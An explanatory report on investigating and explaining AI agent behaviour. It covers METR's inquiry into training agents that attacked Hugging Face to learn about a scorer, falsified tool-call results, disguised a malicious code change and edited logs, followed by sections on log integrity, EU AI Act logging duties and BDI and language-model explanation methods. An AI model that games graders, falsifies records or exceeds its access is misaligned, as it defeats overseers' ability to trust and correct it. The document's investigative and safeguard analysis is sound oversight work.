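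As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. An investigator who looked only at the scorer's code would have had no reason to expect agents to attack another company to learn about it. The false belief that drove their plans appeared only in their messages and reasoning.

METR also examined motives more systematically. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. The model tagged every motive it found, so one agent could have several tags.

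| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts alone do not settle the disagreement, since nearly all the agents showed an interest in the scorer and most also showed one in solutions or transcripts. When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. METR adds that the two motives were often difficult to separate, because an agent might want another agent's transcript for what it revealed about the scorer. METR also did not have time to check the classifications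 carefully. It is reasonably clear that both motives were common, but less certain that the scorer was the more common main motive, although the earlier messages support that ranking.

OpenAI also looked for conditions under which agents were more likely to take part. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to participate. This suggests that agents turned to the board when they were stuck, but neither comparison establishes a cause. An agent with a task it can't solve probably also works for longer, which gives it more time to find the board.

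OpenAI then searched the written reasoning from earlier training runs and found that cheating had become more common as training progressed, and that the training process had sometimes rewarded it. This search addressed how the agents became disposed to act as they did, which METR's investigation did not cover. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full independent investigation should answer that question, as well as whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

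### What the investigators could not settle

METR acknowledges relying heavily on its AI analysts, which produced more than a thousand pages of reports. One initially missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

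About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but doubted they would have noticed if it had lied.

The investigation also illustrates the analytical freedom that Pilditch and colleagues warn about, since the choice of search could greatly change a reader's impression of the agents. A search with narrow criteria found that at least 20% of agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer, gave estimates of around 50%. An earlier search for deception had missed that some agents were successfully falsifying tool results.

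Searches for agents trying to hide from people, rather than from automated checks, found only rare and weak examples, but METR cannot rule out stronger ones. If agents' written reasoning always included whatever influenced them, an agent's failure to mention a motive would be better evidence that it did not have that motive. Whether written reasoning is that complete needs separate testing.

METR does not know why many agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at almost the same moment early on 12 July. Readers of its report also see less than the investigators did, because OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, apart from cases it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

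### Can investigators trust the record?

Before drawing conclusions from a record, an investigator needs to know how much is missing. METR initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later tested this set and found that it contained roughly 30% of the agent activity related to the attack. It then supplied a larger set, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

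To check the larger set, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. They traced 93 to the exact action and another six to an agent or its script, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. They estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the activity itself, because some ended early and others had lost sections when the agents' computing environments were reset.

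This check was possible because the investigators had two records of the same activity. The shop could run a similar check by picking 100 refunds from its payment provider's statement and looking for each one in the agent's traces. The traces alone would not reveal a refund that the agent's instrumentation had missed entirely.

A record can also be complete but false. At least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified tool calls, in which the agent ran a different command from the one shown or changed the result. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

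OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's discovery of the false results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, or it may mean that no agent changed entries after they were stored. METR also found no successful changes to stored entries.

The difference between changing a stored entry and supplying a false one matters for choosing a safeguard. Many agents edited log files inside their own computing environments, but this had no effect on METR's transcripts because a separate mechanism had recorded them. Keeping the record out of the agent's reach therefore helped. Another safeguard is a *hash chain*, in which each entry is stored with a short fingerprint

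hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is a function whose output changes unpredictably when its input changes. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint and all later ones stop matching. An attacker could recompute them all, so a copy of the latest fingerprint has to be kept somewhere safe.

Neither safeguard helps if the entry was false when it arrived, since a hash chain would simply preserve "SPOOFTEST". To detect this, an investigator needs a second record from the other end of the operation, such as the log of the machine that was supposed to run the command. It also helped METR that the agents discussed their tampering openly in their written reasoning and showed little tendency to falsify that reasoning too, but other agents might be less open.

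### How long to keep a record, and who may read it

Delay in copying a record can make it less reliable. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the end of the period METR was investigating. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board and could probably have deleted messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they deleted enough to matter, but an earlier copy would have removed the doubt.

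Investigators may need the model itself as well as the logs. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model responsible for most of the activity. This was an understandable precaution, but it prevented METR from testing how the model behaved under different conditions. So that others can repeat an analysis, Pilditch and colleagues recommend keeping the original transcripts, the method for choosing runs, the configuration, the judges' settings, any custom code and the results. Running the judges again may produce different labels.

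Someone also has to recognise what a record shows while there is still time to act. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring alert at OpenAI led staff to agents using an internal system as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since expanded automated monitoring of its agents' written reasoning. It says the expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this claim in hindsight, after studying the incident.

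An organisation has to protect the information in a detailed record for as long as it keeps the record. Hugging Face's logs contained stolen credentials. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that Hugging Face reconstructed the events using a model on its own hardware, so the logs never left its systems. METR's investigators read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices, and the public received an edited account. A shop could similarly keep customers' messages in a restricted store and give most staff only the order number, the tool calls and the version of the policy page. A reviewer investigating a disputed refund could request the full text.

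### Logging and explanation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes logging requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess whether someone is creditworthy. Four of its articles are particularly relevant:

- **Article 12** requires such systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
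- **Article 19** requires the *provider*, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.
- **Article 26** sets a similar minimum for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

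An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that form part of regulated products, such as lifts. Although Article 86 is in a different chapter from the logging duties, it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

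The shop's refund agent would probably fall outside these rules. A bank's system for assessing loan applicants would generally be covered, but the bank could still struggle to explain a refusal, because Article 12 does not specifically require a log to contain the system's reasons or everything the model received. The six-month minimum could also be too short: if the bank deleted its logs after six months and an applicant asked for an explanation after eight, the bank would have to rely on whatever other records it had kept.

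## Answering "why?" when the system reasons with explicit rules and goals

The bank's task would be easier if its system decided by applying written rules to facts about the applicant. The log could then list each rule and the facts that satisfied it, so it would already contain the reasons for a refusal. Researchers have been building programs that answer questions from such records since the 1970s.

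MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built to advise doctors on bacterial infections, was one of the earliest systems that could answer "why?". It used several hundred rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". To reach a conclusion, MYCIN looked for rules that could establish it, then tried to establish their conditions, and asked the doctor when it lacked a fact. Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. Typing HOW displayed the rules that had established a given conclusion.

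If MYCIN asked whether a patient had serious burns, the doctor could reply WHY. MYCIN might then show a rule that uses burns to help identify the organism, and a second WHY might show that it needed the organism's identity to choose a drug. If the doctor later asked HOW it had identified the organism, MYCIN would list the rules that had succeeded.

Lewis Johnson's Debrief (1994) let a simulated fighter pilot explain its decisions after a mission. Debrief restored the situation in which the pilot had made a decision, varied some of the details and had the pilot decide again. If changing a detail changed the decision, Debrief included that detail in the explanation.

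Andrew Ko and Brad Myers applied similar questions to ordinary software in the Whyline (2004), a debugging tool that let programmers ask why a program did or didn't do something. *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (2019), by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, describes a later version for Java that recorded a run in memory and generated questions and answers from the recording. Developers fixed faults substantially faster with it, but it was not suited to runs that lasted more than a few minutes or handled a lot of data.

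### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

Many agents that can answer "why?" questions follow the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) model. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These terms come from human psychology, but a belief in such a program is just a stored statement, like "there is beer in the fridge".

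The programmer also supplies a library of plans, each with three parts:

trigger : conditions ← steps

When something happens, such as the arrival of a new goal, the *interpreter* (the program that runs the agent) finds the plans with a matching trigger. It discards any whose conditions do not hold according to the agent's current beliefs, selects one of the rest and starts carrying out its steps. A step can be an action, a change to the agent's beliefs or a further goal, which may trigger another plan.

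Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, use the example of a household robot that brings its owner beer. These are four of its plans, with plain names and descriptions in place of the code:

| Plan | Trigger | Conditions | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | The owner asks for a beer | None | Adopt the goal that the owner has a beer |
| Walk | That goal | Not at the fridge | Move towards the fridge |
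| Fetch | That goal | At the fridge, beer available, not holding a beer | Open the fridge, take a beer |
| Order | That goal | At the fridge, no beer available | Order five beers |

In one run, the robot ordered beer when its owner might have expected it to take one from the fridge. The trace included these events, grouped by the interpreter's cycles:

| Cycle | Events |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Belief added: beer is available in the fridge |
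| 3 | Belief added: the owner has asked for a beer. Plan selected: Accept. Goal added: the owner has a beer |
| 4 | Plan selected: Walk. Action: move towards the fridge |
| 8 | Belief added: at the fridge. Belief removed: beer is available. Plan selected: Order. Action: order five beers |

### Why did the robot order beer?

A program can answer this question by working backwards through the trace:

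1. It finds the action, which is the order in cycle 8.
2. It finds the plan that contained the action by searching back for the latest plan selection that belongs to the same intention. This was Order.
3. It finds the goal that triggered the plan, which was for the owner to have a beer.
4. It finds the beliefs that satisfied the plan's conditions. The robot believed that it was at the fridge and no longer believed that beer was available.
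5. It finds the events that produced those beliefs. Both changes happened in cycle 8.

The program can explain the goal in the same way. The robot adopted the goal in cycle 3 because it had selected Accept, which it did because the owner asked for a beer. In plain language, the robot ordered beer because its owner wanted one and the fridge had none.

Koeman and colleagues define the procedure recursively for Gwendolen, a BDI programming language. In simplified form, if the agent performed action *a* at step N of trace T, then

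why(a, N, T) = "the agent selected plan P at step N′" because why(selection of P, N′, T),

where P contains *a* and N′ is the most recent matching step before N. The reason for selecting P is that its conditions held and its triggering event had occurred. A user can ask about either of these in turn, all the way back to the start of the run.

Step 2 must match the intention because an agent can alternate between several goals. If the robot were also vacuuming, the last plan it selected before ordering beer might be a plan for vacuuming. Koeman and colleagues therefore give each intention a number and search only for events with the same number.

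Looking backwards like this requires a record of the agent's earlier states. An ordinary debugger pauses a program at a chosen point and runs it forward from there. *Omniscient debugging* instead records enough of the run to reconstruct any earlier point. Storing the agent's full state at every step would slow it down considerably, but Koeman and others had already found that storing each change to its beliefs and goals was enough. The 2019 system also records which plans were applicable, which one the agent selected and how its intentions changed.

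### Why did it order beer instead of taking one?

The owner may really want to know why the robot didn't take a beer from the fridge. A *contrastive* explanation addresses the difference between what happened and an alternative, which researchers call the *foil*. Koeman and colleagues left why-not questions for later work. Davies and Esfandiari answer questions of the form "why X rather than Y?" in four steps:

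1. **Find the real plan, R.** The robot ordered beer as part of Order.
2. **Find a plan for the foil, F.** Fetch is the plan whose steps include taking a beer. If several plans qualified, the program would choose the one whose trigger and conditions had most in common with R's.
3. **Find what F required and R did not.** If Pre(P) is the set containing plan P's trigger and conditions, the difference is Δ = Pre(F) \ Pre(R).
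4. **Find the event that ruled out F.** For each condition in Δ, the program searches back from the moment the agent selected R for the latest event that left the condition unsatisfied.

Fetch and Order have the same trigger, and both require the robot to be at the fridge. Fetch also requires that beer is available and that the robot isn't already holding one, so Δ contains both conditions. Davies and Esfandiari list only the availability of beer, which does not quite follow from their formula. Their final answer is still right because the robot was not holding a beer, so step 4 finds no event that made this condition fail. The only relevant event is in cycle 8, when the belief that beer was available was removed.

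This procedure can produce an accurate answer that is little use to the person asking. In another of their examples, a self-driving vehicle turns left at an intersection where it usually turns right. The removal of a stored route choice ruled out the right turn, so the shortest answer would be that the vehicle turned left because it had stopped planning to turn right. An occupant would want to know about the heavy traffic that prompted the change. Davies and Esfandiari allow the program to follow the chain of causes further back, but only if the trace links the belief change to whatever caused it.

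Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, takes a different approach. He starts with a full explanation and filters it. The full explanation can contain three kinds of factor: desires, beliefs and *valuings*, which are preferences for one option over another. In his example, an agent that wants coffee can get it from a kitchen that requires a staff card, from a colleague called Ann or from a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full explanation for fetching the card has six factors:

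- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why the system fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two factors remain relevant: it had its own card and preferred to use it. The other factors explain why it chose the kitchen, where it would have needed to go with either card. If the person doesn't name an alternative, Winikoff's method identifies the possible foils and keeps every factor relevant to at least one of them. The program by Davies and Esfandiari cannot handle an open question like this.

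Winikoff also generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans to see how much shorter the contrastive explanations were than the full ones. The median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant once the full ones contained more than about ten factors, so the filter shortened long explanations the most.

### Turning the trace into words

Users shouldn't have to read program code to understand why a robot did something. Koeman and colleagues use a dictionary that maps each expression in the code to an ordinary phrase, and their program gives only the reason for selecting a plan unless the user asks for more. In one example, the program explains why a robot lifted some rubble, and the user can click on the robot's belief about its location to see where that belief came from.

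Koeman and colleagues also tried the system on a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The program's developers thought the explanations would be useful to its expected users, who are experts in flying such aircraft and inspecting offshore structures. The researchers describe this feedback as informal and had not yet tested the explanations with those users.

Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems*, generate explanations for different readers from the same log. They propose an implementation level for developers, a knowledge level for designers and a domain level for users. Applied to the household robot, the levels might look like this:

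| Level | Description of the same event |
| --- | --- |
| Implementation | Removed belief `available(beer,fridge)` |
| Knowledge | I no longer believe that beer is available in the fridge |
| Domain | The fridge has run out of beer |

Rules convert patterns of events at one level into events at the next. For example, the interpreter might remove an old belief and add a new one, which the knowledge level can describe as a single update. Because every level draws on the same log, a designer who doubts a sentence in the explanation could look up the log entries it is based on.

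Yan and colleagues built their prototype on a platform for systems with several agents, but explained each agent separately in this first study. If a second robot took the last beer, the first robot's log would record that beer was no longer available, but an explanation based only on that log could not include the other robot. They suggest that logs of messages, the shared environment and the agents' organisation could eventually fill such gaps.

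Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, in *The Secret Life of Traces* (2026), want to use one trace for explanation, safety monitoring and learning. Their architecture, NOVAE, defines a trace as

⟨run event, [(S₀, C₀), …, (Sₙ, Cₙ)], final state⟩,

where the run event starts the system, each S is a state and each C is a *changer*, meaning anything that changes the state, such as an action or a new belief. A safety monitor needs only the changers, because it checks whether the agent's behaviour follows a specification. An explainer needs the states too, because a plan's conditions depend on what the agent believed at the time. The explainer sits behind an interface that keeps a model of the user and uses it to filter the answers.

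Ancona and colleagues have built examples of the parts but have not yet combined them. Their logger can record a cleaning robot's beliefs, plans and choices, but they had to convert its traces by hand before the explainer could use them.

### Did contrastive explanations help people?

To test his explanations, Winikoff randomly assigned adults recruited online to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read about three situations involving a robot making pancakes and three involving an unmanned aircraft helping with search and rescue. In one, the robot had no mixer and mixed the ingredients by hand. The full explanation gave the robot's goals of making pancake mix and making pancakes, along with its lack of a mixer. The contrastive explanation mentioned only the missing mixer.

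Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104, after excluding 30 people who failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent. The published averages are consistent with groups of 34 or 35 people. The table shows median trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Contrastive explanation | Full explanation | No explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
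| Search-and-rescue aircraft | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

A later passage in the paper swaps the robot and aircraft medians for full explanations, but full explanations have the lowest median for both systems either way. Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the aircraft). Neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation in its effect on trust.

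Full explanations appeared to do harm when the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and when the aircraft flew towards a charging station. In both situations, people who received a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce confidence.

At the end of the survey, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation directly. They preferred the full version in these two situations, preferred the contrastive version in the other two pancake situations, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. Asking people which explanation they like is therefore a poor way to find out which one will make them confident in a system.

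The choice of foil may account for some of these preferences. The contrastive explanation for the pancake compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake. It included the fact that the robot had a spatula but left out that the first side was ready, which is probably what someone wondering about the flip would want to know. Similarly, the aircraft's contrastive explanation compared flying to the charging station with charging immediately, so it included the fact that the aircraft had not reached the station but left out the low battery. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

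Other results were weaker. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in perceived quality or in whether people found the level of detail right. Contrastive explanations improved people's ratings of their own understanding in only one of six situations (p = 0.041). If there were no real effect and the six tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about a quarter of the time.

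The wording may also have put full explanations at a disadvantage. In two situations, the aircraft had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation mentioned a task to guide a rescuer instead. A participant who noticed the mismatch might reasonably have trusted the aircraft less.

Both systems acted sensibly in all six situations, so greater trust was appropriate. A tester would also need to know whether explanations help people notice bad decisions, which the study did not examine.

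### Why these answers can be faithful

The explanation of the household robot's decision cites conditions that the interpreter checked when it selected the plan. If the robot had still believed that beer was available, the interpreter would have ruled out Order and could have selected Fetch. The explanation can therefore be faithful by the stricter standard, because it identifies what produced the decision. The shop agent's story about a faulty item had no comparable link to its decision to issue the refund.

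A program can still give a wrong explanation if it relies on the plans as written and ignores what happened in a particular run. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues therefore attach times to each desire, belief and preference. Their example is a robot that searches a grid for rubbish. It found none at time 1 and moved on, then found some at time 2 and picked it up. When they asked why it had picked up the rubbish, the explanation included both "no rubbish" at time 1 and "rubbish" at time 2. The times keep these reasons from contradicting each other and let a reader see that the robot kept searching because the first place was clean and picked up rubbish because the second was not.

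Winikoff and colleagues argue that their method may include unnecessary factors or leave out detail when the trace is incomplete, but will not give incorrect reasons. This claim depends on several assumptions, including that the program can identify which plan each action belongs to. Mistakes can also enter when the program translates the reasons into everyday language. If a programmer entered the wrong phrase in the dictionary used for translation, the user would get a false explanation even if the trace was accurate.

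### Where the explanation runs out

A faithful explanation can contain a false belief. If a faulty sensor had failed to detect the beer in the fridge, the robot would still have ordered more because it believed there was none. Dennis and colleagues make a similar distinction when they prove that agents are safe. Proving □¬bad (nothing bad ever happens) is very hard, so they prove □B¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening). The proof covers the agent's choices but not the accuracy of its sensors or the effects of its actions, and an explanation based only on the agent's beliefs has the same limit.

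The trace also records no event for some beliefs. A programmer might define beer as "available" whenever the stock is above zero, and the interpreter would compute this each time it checked a plan. When the last beer was taken, the trace would record the change in stock but might never record that beer had become unavailable. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that their search can fail in such cases unless the system also logs the results of these rules.

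The trace also rarely contains the programmer's reasons. If the owner asked why the robot ordered five beers, the program could answer only that the plan specifies five. William Clancey identified this problem in MYCIN in the 1980s. One of its rules advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children but did not include the reason, which is that the drug can permanently stain their developing teeth. When a doctor asked WHY, MYCIN could display the rule but not justify it.

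A similar gap appears when several plans are applicable. Winikoff's coffee example treats an available option that the agent did not choose as one it preferred less. By default, however, Gwendolen takes the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. Saying that the agent "preferred" this plan would suggest a judgement that perhaps nobody made. AgentSpeaX avoids this by mentioning a preference only when it has separate information about one.

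Long traces can also overwhelm users. The cleaning robot's log in the paper by Ancona and colleagues runs to 20 lines for a single cycle, even with some of the plans left out. Systems that let users keep asking "why?" avoid this at first, but users may have to ask many questions before reaching the event that mattered. Contrastive questions shorten the search only if the user already knows which action was surprising and what should have happened instead.

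Learned components are the hardest to explain in this way. Ancona and colleagues describe an agent that uses a neural network to find its way around an office. The agent's explicit rules determine which neighbouring areas it can enter, and the network gives each permitted move a *Q-value*, an estimate of the total future reward. If the trace stores these values, a program can use it to explain that the agent went into the corridor because that move had the highest value, but not why the network gave that move such a high value. During training, the agent also makes some moves at random, so the trace has to record which ones.

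Explicit rules around a learned component can still explain part of a decision. In the office, they explain why the agent never tried to enter a room that wasn't next to it. A language-model agent may have similar rules about which tools it can use, but the model usually chooses among those tools, and it has no library of plans whose conditions a program could check.

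## Turning a language-model agent's trace into an explanation

The trace of a language-model agent contains what the model received, what it wrote and which tools it called, but no rule that links them. A program that explains why the agent issued a refund, for example, therefore has to infer which inputs mattered, such as the customer's request, the order date or the policy page.

The easiest approach is to give a language model the whole trace and ask for an explanation. The explanation will probably read well, but nothing ties its sentences to particular entries in the trace. Vineis and colleagues instead ask a language model for many small judgements, each with a pointer to the trace, and use ordinary code to check and combine them.

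### From the trace to a narrative

Their method has six steps:

1. A program converts the trace into a standard sequence of steps. It sorts what it finds into six types: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error and final response.
2. A language model splits the user's goal into *requirements* that someone could check separately. If a user asks which of two film directors is older, the requirements might be the two directors' names, their dates of birth and the comparison.
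3. For each step of the run, the model proposes which requirements the agent now treats as settled and what evidence there is for each one. Every proposal has to point to the entry in the trace that supports it.
4. Code rejects any proposal whose pointer leads nowhere or to the wrong type of entry.
5. Code compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and gives each requirement a label. The labelled steps make up a *structured report*.
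6. A language model turns the report into a short explanation of each step and a summary of the run. Its instructions forbid it to add anything that is not in the report.

The conversion in step 1 lets the same method work on agents built in different ways. It also keeps what the agent typed into a tool separate from what the tool returned, which the later comparison depends on. However, Wang and colleagues caution in their survey that records with the same structure may not mean the same thing. For example, a "reflection" could be a plan one agent wrote before acting or a summary another agent wrote afterwards.

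### Eight ways in which behaviour and evidence can combine

After each step t, the report holds three yes-or-no entries for every requirement r:

(βₜ(r), εₜⁱⁿᵗ(r), εₜᵉˣᵗ(r)).

The *behavioural commitment* β is "yes" if the agent acts as though the requirement is settled. The method infers this from the agent's next action, aₜ₊₁. The *internal evidence* εⁱⁿᵗ comes from the agent itself, for example from its reflections or the text it enters into a tool. The *external evidence* εᵉˣᵗ comes from the agent's surroundings, for example from tool results. An entry can be "yes" only if it has at least one valid pointer.

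Three such entries allow eight combinations. The examples in the table all concern the requirement that an order is within the refund window.

| Commitment | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | Tool results show that the order qualifies, the agent writes this down, and it issues the refund |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded | The agent writes that the order qualifies without looking anything up, and issues the refund |
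| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | Tool results show that the order qualifies, and the agent issues the refund without comment |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap | The agent has no dates yet and is still looking for them |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | The agent issues the refund with no dates and no comment |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | The agent writes that the order qualifies, then keeps looking |
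| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | Tool results show that the order qualifies, but the agent keeps looking |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | Tool results show that the order qualifies, the agent writes this down, then keeps looking |

Vineis and colleagues treat the first four combinations as agreement between behaviour and evidence, and the other four as mismatches. But a mismatch is not always a fault. An agent that searches again after finding an answer may be sensibly double-checking it.

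The self-grounded label is more worrying because it counts as agreement even though the agent's own words are the only support. If a model invented a fact in its reasoning and later relied on it, the requirement would be labelled self-grounded. Anyone using the labels to look for unsupported behaviour should therefore check these cases too.

### The refund run

One can apply the method to what the shop's agent said by treating each of its two claims as a requirement. The table again lists commitment, internal evidence and external evidence, in that order.

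| Point in the run | "The order was within the refund window" | "The item was faulty" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After looking up the order | No, no, no: genuine gap | No, no, no: genuine gap |
| After writing "within the window" | Yes, yes, yes: fully grounded | No, no, no: genuine gap |
| After issuing the refund | Yes, yes, yes: fully grounded | Yes, no, no: ungrounded |

The delivery date, the policy page and the agent's own note support the claim about the window. The claim about the fault is left ungrounded at the end, because no earlier entry mentions a fault and the agent's next action is to give the customer this reason.

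The fully grounded claim was false because the policy page was outdated. The labels don't show this, since they only show whether the record supports a claim. A tester could find the unchecked assumption, but only by thinking to add the requirement "the policy page is current". That requirement would be labelled ungrounded because the agent relied on the page without checking that it was current.

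In their experiments, Vineis and colleagues drew up all the requirements from the user's question before looking at the run. For a refund request, the list might well include the refund window, but it would be unlikely to include a fault that the agent first mentioned in its last message. The method also lets a program add requirements as the run proceeds, which might catch the agent's claim about the fault.

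The pointers have another weakness. Code can easily confirm that a pointer leads to a tool result, but this does not show that the result supports the claim. If the model wrongly cited the order details as evidence of a fault, the pointer would still pass. The method has an optional further check that accepts evidence only if the cited text entails the requirement.

### How accurate were the reports?

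Vineis and colleagues tried the method on 548 traces of agents that use tools to answer questions. They built two agents and ran each on 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. One agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls (the ReAct design), and the other plans, acts and reflects in a loop. The remaining 116 traces came from TRAIL, a published collection of agent traces, and covered the same GAIA questions.

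For 32 of the traces, which covered 12 different questions, a person read the original trace and wrote a structured report by hand. The researchers then scored each automatic report against the handwritten one:

fidelity = (requirement entries that match) / (all requirement entries in the handwritten report),

where both counts cover every step of the run. If a run had five steps with two requirements at each, the score would be out of ten.

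The method's reports scored 0.816 on average. For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the same converted trace, requirements and report format, and asked it to fill in the whole report at once. Those reports averaged 0.061, and 74% scored zero.

The scoring accounts for part of this gap. An entry counts as a match only if the commitment, the evidence, the pointers, the label and any change since the previous step are all correct. In the full method, code computes the label and the changes, so they always follow from the other entries. A model that fills in everything at once can assess the evidence correctly but still fail to match because it chose the wrong label. The handwritten reports also follow the researchers' own format, so the score measures how well a method completes that format, not how well it explains a run in general.

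Scores also depended on where the traces came from. They averaged 0.904 for the ReAct agent and 0.842 for the planning agent, but only 0.644 for the TRAIL traces. The TRAIL traces were all short, so length is unlikely to be the cause of their low scores. They mostly contain the agent's reasoning and do not show explicit calls to external tools, so there is less external evidence to cite. There were only eight of them and their scores varied widely, but the low average is consistent with the researchers' warning that incomplete logging limits what the method can reconstruct.

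### How people judged the explanations

People also rated explanations produced in three ways: by the full method, by its final step applied to a report that the model had filled in all at once, and by a direct request to explain the trace. The table shows the percentage of favourable ratings. The faithfulness figures include explanations that people considered only partly faithful.

| What people rated | Full method (32) | Report filled in at once (31) | Direct request (26) |
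| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful to the trace | 100% | 87% | 54% |
| Covers the essential information | 94% | 48% | 73% |
| Good explanation overall | 97% | 55% | 31% |

People judged 46% of the directly requested explanations unfaithful to the trace, although they found most of them reasonably complete. Someone who pastes a log into a chatbot and asks what happened may therefore get an explanation that seems to cover everything important but misdescribes the run.

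In the middle column, the reports scored almost nothing for fidelity, yet people judged most of the resulting explanations at least partly faithful, although many were incomplete. The low scores therefore do not mean that the reports were mostly false. Much of the improvement in faithfulness may come from making the model fill in a structured report and then write only from that report. The careful extraction and checking seem to matter more for completeness. The comparison is not exact, because the direct request produced no explanation for six of the 32 traces.

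Across the full set, the direct request failed on 99 of the 548 traces, even with up to 20 attempts each, while the full method never failed. Some traces were too long for the free service the researchers used, so a paid service might have narrowed this gap. They also used the same lightweight model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, for all three approaches, which makes the comparison fair, but a stronger model might need less help to explain a trace directly.

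Vineis and colleagues used another language model as a judge to rate more explanations than people could read. The model rated overall quality much more leniently than people did. Among 23 directly requested explanations that both rated, people approved of 22% and the model 83%. The model may have given more weight to fluent writing than people did.

The judge was stricter than people about faithfulness. It flagged 14 of the 16 explanations that people considered unfaithful, along with 20 that people had accepted. A judge like this might help choose which explanations a person should check. It is less suitable for comparing methods, because it rated faithfulness against the full method's report instead of the original trace. Explanations written from that report therefore have an advantage.

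The human results come from only twelve questions, and only one person annotated each trace. Question answering also suits the method, because the question usually makes clear what the agent has to establish. An agent that issues refunds or changes files also has to follow rules that the user never mentions, and Vineis and colleagues have not yet tested their method on such tasks.

### Faithful to the trace or to the cause

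Suppose the shop tried two versions of its agent. One compares the order date with the policy and refuses late requests. The other always searches for the policy, writes "within the window" and approves the request. For the customer in the example, both versions would leave the same trace, so the method would produce the same report.

"The agent issued the refund after it found a page that allowed 60 days" accurately describes either trace. "The agent issued the refund because the page allowed 60 days" is true only of the version that compares the dates. The structured report supports only the first sentence, but readers who ask why the refund happened will probably take it to mean the second, especially if the explanation lists the policy page just before the refund.

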